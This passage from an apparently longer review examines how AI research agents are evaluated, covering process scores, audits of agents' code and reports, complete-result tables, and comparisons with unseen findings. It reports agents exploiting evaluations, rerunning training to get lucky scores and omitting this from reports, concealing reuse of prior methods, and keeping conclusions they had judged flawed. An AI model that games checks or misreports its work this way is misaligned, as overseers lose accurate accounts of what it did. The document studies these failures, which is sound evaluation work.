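Some of the failures may already be less common in newer models. Most of the detailed evidence about poor experiment design comes from tests of Sonnet 4.6, whereas GPT-6 Astra designed controlled experiments without help. Astra got a perfect score on those 15 simpler systems, but in ACED, where the worlds have hidden causes and misleading measurements, it repaired about half the worlds and explained fewer.

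### When the variables are not on a list

In most of these worlds, the agent starts with a list of everything it can measure or change. Seven variables allow about 1.1 billion causal graphs without loops, but the right one is always among them. A research agent may not start with every variable it needs. To find out why a shorter attention window helps, for example, it must first think of counting the tokens the model trains on, and nothing in the results table suggests doing so.

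CausalGame comes somewhat closer to this. In its other main group of scenarios, drones are lost at low altitude because of electromagnetic interference, which the agent can't see at first. The drones need shielding, but the obvious response is a better engine for flying higher. Only two attempts reached the best range of survival rates in these scenarios, and neither earned any points for causal reasoning. But shielding was one of the available options, so the agent could choose it without thinking of the cause.

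Simulated worlds also keep agents from using background knowledge that helps them in real research. The agent in *Meta-Harness* suspected that cleanup instructions were making a model delete files it still needed, a guess that relied on knowing how computers work. Such knowledge is useless when the variables have random names or roles. These tests may therefore underestimate agents in familiar fields and overestimate them where nobody has named the important variable.

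A test closer to real research could plant a known fault in a real training program, such as a setting that slows down only some of the updates. The designer would know the cause, and the agent could use its knowledge of training but would have to think of measuring the time per update. This would still cover only mechanisms that someone already understands, whereas evaluations on real research tasks can include discoveries that nobody planted.

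## Judging explanations in real research

Evaluators of real research have no known mechanism to check an explanation against, so they judge how the agent worked, test its claims with further experiments, or compare its results with a finding it hasn't seen. Each approach gives useful evidence, but an agent can do well on any of them with a wrong explanation.

### Scoring the process

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked at what happens during a run as well as how it ends. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors or improving a small model, with two to twelve hours for each. An automatic verifier scored each version from 0 to 1 relative to a deliberately weak starting program and an expert's solution. Each model tried each task three times. Fixed formulas, rather than a language model's opinion, then turned the recorded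 scores into three measures:

- Solution framing is high if the agent reaches a good score early and goes on to improve it.
- Execution is high if the versions run and give correct results, with a deduction for failed builds.
- Feedback control is high if the agent keeps its best result to the end and recovers quickly after a version that scores worse.

All seven models scored well on execution (0.88 to 0.97). They differed more in framing (0.47 to 0.61) and feedback control (0.77 to 0.93). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final scores and identical framing scores, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution and Gemini on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

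But Gemini's lead in feedback control is misleading. It submitted only 2.5 versions per run on average, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5, so it had few chances to lower its score. When its score dropped, it earned 32% of the available credit for recovering, while GPT-5.5 earned 61%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short run can score well without showing that the agent can handle setbacks.

None of these measures depends on what the agent believed. If a lucky guess and a well-reasoned hypothesis lead to the same change, they get the same credit for framing. The measures can also penalise a good test. If an agent submitted the equal-token run for the shorter attention window, the lower score would count as a setback.

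Li and colleagues also sorted the best solution from each set of three runs by originality. Of 252 solutions, 111 combined known techniques, 16 exploited the evaluation, and three were new approaches. A language model sorted them, and people rechecked the solutions it had labelled new, so the standard for "new" was probably stricter than for "exploit".

### Reading the agent's files

An evaluator can learn more by comparing the agent's report with its code and data. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 research tasks from published papers in seven fields. The agent received the background and the unsolved problem, but not the published result. Eight agents, each with a different model, attempted every task once. A judging agent then read the code, logs, data and report from each of the 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure. These are the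 ones that bear most directly on hypotheses and controls:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a critical flaw in its own work but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The agent relied on circular checks or similar shortcuts | 69.0% |
| The agent left contrary evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
| An experiment did not test the hypothesis it was meant to test | 52.5% |
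| The agent reported a side effect of its own procedure as a finding | 52.4% |
| The condition for disproving the hypothesis was out of reach | 44.6% |
| The agent reasoned backward from the conclusion it wanted | 39.2% |

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's energy load, and reported that the simple model did 22.4% better. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. The agent called the main result "uninterpretable" in its self-review, yet the abstract still opened with it. Retraining the network or adding a basic forecast for comparison would have taken little effort.

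Fei and colleagues suggest the surrounding software could reject such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They didn't test this, but it would give the agent's self-criticism a consequence, which the written templates in earlier studies mostly didn't do.

The paper attributes the shared failures to the models rather than to the software around them, but its evidence is weak because it never ran the same model in two different agents. It also has no figures for human researchers, who overclaim too.

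The judge makes mistakes. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, 85% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels, and it found 81% of the failures the experts marked. If those rates held for every kind of failure, the errors would nearly cancel out, and the 52.5% in the table would become about 56%. But Fei and colleagues don't report the rates for each kind separately, and they consider the labels for failures of self-criticism, including the most common one in the table, less reliable than the rest.

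### What released code can't show

Publishing the code lets other people repeat an experiment, but the repeat has the same design flaws. Even a perfect reproduction wouldn't show that the experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

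If an agent made Zanolini and Le's changes to depth and learning rate in one edit, it might wrongly credit the learning rate for the large gain. Rerunning its code would not reveal the mistake, because the code would still include the smaller depth and produce the same gain.

The survey also warns about comparisons that the agent tried and left out. If an agent tests a useless change on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show an effect. The released code may contain only that measure.

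The survey's remedy is to rerun the experiment with a single controlled change. It cites a study of failed agent runs in which a language model reading the log identified the responsible step with close to chance accuracy, while replaying the run with one step changed was far more reliable. Released code is still valuable because it makes such reruns possible.

### Testing claims against complete results

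Running new experiments for every claim is expensive, but researchers can avoid this when a table already holds the results of every experiment they would need. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used two public tables of this kind. NAS-Bench-201 covers all $5^6 = 15{,}625$ image classifiers with a certain layout, which has six connections and five possible operations for each. HPOBench covers 30,000 configurations of a small neural network, with five training runs of each.

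The models had to propose interactions, for example that a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing. Let $e(p)$ be the change in accuracy when someone makes the edit in network $p$, and let $C$ be the condition. The claim is about

$$D = E[e(p) \mid C] - E[e(p) \mid \text{not } C],$$

with the averages taken over all networks in the table. A claim about NAS-Bench-201 counts as true if $D$ has the predicted sign on all three of its image datasets and is at least 2 percentage points in size. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Because the table contains every combination, the rest of the network can't act as a confounder. But the claims don't include a mechanism, so the test shows whether an interaction exists and not whether the model knows why.

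A true claim may also be obvious. Yang and Shi therefore had a panel of other language models rate every possible claim without seeing the results. Such ratings are often too high or too low, so a statistical model converted them into the rate at which similarly rated claims turn out to be true. If $T_h$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\pi_h$ is this calibrated probability, a set of claims scores

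$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h).$$

A true claim adds 0.7 if the panel gave it a 30% chance of being true, and 0.1 if the panel gave it a 90% chance. A false claim that the panel gave a 90% chance subtracts 0.9. A set with $R = 2$ contains two more true claims than expected from the panel's ratings.

Yang and Shi preregistered their criteria and tested whether experiments helped a model propose claims. In one condition, the model designed 100 small experiments, each making one edit to one network or configuration, and read the results before proposing ten claims. In the other, it proposed ten claims without experiments.

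| Model | Benchmark | True claims without experiments | True claims with experiments | Change in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | NAS-Bench-201 | 79% | 45% | −0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | NAS-Bench-201 | 87% | 75% | +0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | NAS-Bench-201 | 69% | 50% | +1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HPOBench | 82% | 83% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HPOBench | 90% | 89% | +0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | HPOBench | 89% | 94% | +0.94 |

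Only Astra's gains in $R$ were clearly larger than chance would explain. Astra did use the results, because it scored 0.85 to 1.42 higher with the real values than when Yang and Shi shuffled or withheld the values from the same experiments. But on NAS-Bench-201, its claims became more surprising and less often true. On HPOBench, having Astra draft 40 claims in a single request worked about as well and used about two thirds as many tokens.

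Sonnet seems to have trusted its experiments too much. Each experiment showed the effect of an edit in a single network, while each claim was about the average effect over thousands. In 37% of Sonnet's claims on NAS-Bench-201, the experiments contradicted the direction it had thought more likely beforehand. Only 24% of those claims were true, compared with 56% when the experiments and the earlier belief agreed. Sonnet needed to try each edit in several networks rather than repeat the same experiments, because the benchmark's results contain almost no noise.

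Better prompting helped Sonnet more. An automated search found a procedure in which the model drafts 30 claims and keeps the ten it rates at least 55% likely but predicts other models will rate below 50%. In new runs on NAS-Bench-201, this raised $R$ by 1.77 and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. However, much of the gain came from a few claims that recurred in many runs, and Yang and Shi confirmed the gain for only one model on one benchmark.

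The procedure may not work for the reason its instructions suggest, either. When Yang and Shi asked Sonnet about the claims separately, it rated 45% of the claims it had dropped as at least 55% likely, but only 27% of those it had kept.

So the 100 experiments did not clearly beat better prompting. The setting probably favours prompting, though, because both tables are public and the models may have memorised parts of them. Without running any experiments, Opus and Astra would rate a true claim above a false one about nine times out of ten. Experiments should help more when the models have memorised less of the data.

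Yang and Shi also tuned one set of instructions to raise the ratings a language model gave claims for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%. For Opus on HPOBench, it dropped from 90% to 42%. The tuned instructions banned two kinds of claim as too obvious, and on NAS-Bench-201 those two kinds were the most often true. In real research, nobody has the complete table, so researchers would have seen only the better ratings.

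Yang and Shi registered their criteria in advance, but this did not prevent them from using a badly designed measure. At first, they asked the panel only how likely $D$ was to be positive, and treated the remainder as the chance that it was negative. Suppose the panel gives a positive effect 20%, a negative effect 10% and no real effect 70%. A claim that the effect is negative would then get a probability of 80% instead of 10%, and would look obvious. Three rounds of planned tests confirmed that experiments helped the Claude models under this measure, but the benefit disappeared once the measure was corrected.

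### Comparing with a finding the agent hasn't seen

Complete tables exist only for narrow questions. For broader ones, evaluators can give an agent a problem that people solved after the model's training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method for the later stages of language model training, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

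Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out the part of the method that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to.

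Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. Both agents also explained their mechanisms in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. A reader who judged the explanations by their detail would have been badly misled, because the mechanisms did little, as an ablation would have shown.

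Agents had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to think of it, so the low scores don't show that poor hypotheses were the main obstacle. Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its report did not mention, and Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match SDPO even when Epoch gave it the paper. The results so far also cover only one paper, and the test stops measuring discovery once a model has read it.

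Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story, describes another test. A team including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two new papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors graded its work 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, but it committed to a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when its method failed. It then kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. The authors knew these problems far better than an ordinary reviewer would, though they may also have preferred their own approach.

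*Autonomous Research Agents* points out that tests like these depend on a discovery people have already made, so they can't confirm a new one. The tests also reward results more than understanding. InnovationEval would give no credit to an agent that correctly worked out why its own method fails.

### The comparison that would test the central claim

To find out whether causal hypotheses make an agent's results better, researchers would have to vary the hypotheses and hold everything else fixed. Let $H = 1$ if the agent must state a mechanism, a prediction and a falsifier, and may spend some of its runs on testing them. Let $H = 0$ if it uses the same number of tokens and runs to propose, compare and refine changes without explaining them. Both versions use the same model and tools, start from the same program, and can read the same code, scores and execution traces. If $V_{\text{new}}$ is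 the quality of the final program under conditions the agent never experienced, the effect to measure is

$$E[V_{\text{new}} \mid do(H = 1)] - E[V_{\text{new}} \mid do(H = 0)].$$

The new conditions should be ones where a wrong explanation is likely to matter. In autoresearch, both agents could search with five-minute runs, and the researchers could then train the final programs for an hour, on different text or on another processor. The researchers should choose these conditions in advance and hide them from the agents. They should also report the five-minute scores, since an agent that uses runs to test explanations may score worse on those but better under the new conditions.

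An agent in the $H = 0$ condition may still think about causes without writing them down, so the comparison would measure the value of requiring explicit hypotheses. Designers of research loops have to decide whether to require them. To check whether the content of the explanations matters, the researchers could have a fresh agent adapt each final program to the new conditions, using either the program's own explanation or one from an unrelated search. Yang and Shi's test with shuffled results used the same idea.

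The study would need many different tasks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a single search varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the benefit of hypotheses varies between tasks by the same amount. With $n$ tasks and $m$ searches per condition on each task, the standard error of the average benefit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.05^2/m}{n}}.$$

An 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.03 then requires about 65 tasks with one search per condition, or about 26 tasks with ten searches per condition. Across the two conditions, the first design takes 130 searches and the second takes 520, so adding tasks requires far fewer searches than repeating them. Li and colleagues paid about $90 in model fees for a run with Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, 130 searches would cost about $12,000, plus the computing for the experiments.

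Several existing studies contain parts of this design.

| Study | What it compared | What it did not hold fixed or test |
|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Harness* | The same agent with and without execution traces | The agents had different information, and all of them could form hypotheses |
| ExpEvolve | An agent with the same 20 past attempts, with and without extracted ideas | The version with ideas made extra model calls, and the ideas were associations |
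| EvoSCM | An agent with and without predictions before each experiment | The version without predictions also lost its list of failed ones, and all tests ran in simulators |
| Chen and colleagues on alignment failures | Agents' methods on held-out tests and larger models | No group of agents worked without hypotheses |
| Li and colleagues, within a task | The same half-finished program, with and without the agent's experience | The agent lost all its notes and memory, and only the same task counted |
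| Li and colleagues, between tasks | New tasks with and without lessons from an earlier one | The lessons added information and did not have to be causal |

Li and colleagues' within-task test has the cleanest starting point. Halfway through a run, they let one copy of the agent continue normally and restarted another with the same program but without its memory, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version scored higher on average when the agent kept its experience, by 0.036 to 0.145. This shows that agents learn something useful during a run, but the erased material included tuned settings and lists of dead ends as well as any explanations.

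Li and colleagues' test between tasks comes closer to measuring transfer. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from one task, then attempted other tasks with it. The average change in score ranged from −0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gains may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose tasks on which the models' earlier runs had left room for improvement, then used those same runs as the baseline. Tasks with unlucky earlier runs were therefore more likely to be included, and new runs on them would tend to score better even without lessons.

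All three models tested with both did better with lessons than with access to the complete files from the earlier task. In *Meta-Harness*, however, full traces worked much better than summaries. The two results may be compatible, because an agent repairing a program needs the details of its failures, while an agent on a new task mainly needs the information that carries over.

A causal explanation might have helped in one of the failed transfers. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned from an earlier task that storing results for reuse makes a program faster. It spent six rounds applying this lesson to a text-comparison program, but most of the inputs appeared only once, so storing results added work. Li and colleagues could test the value of explanations directly by giving agents the same lessons with and without the reasons. With its reason, the lesson "store results" would become "store results,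 because the same inputs keep coming back", and the agent could check whether inputs repeat before changing any code.
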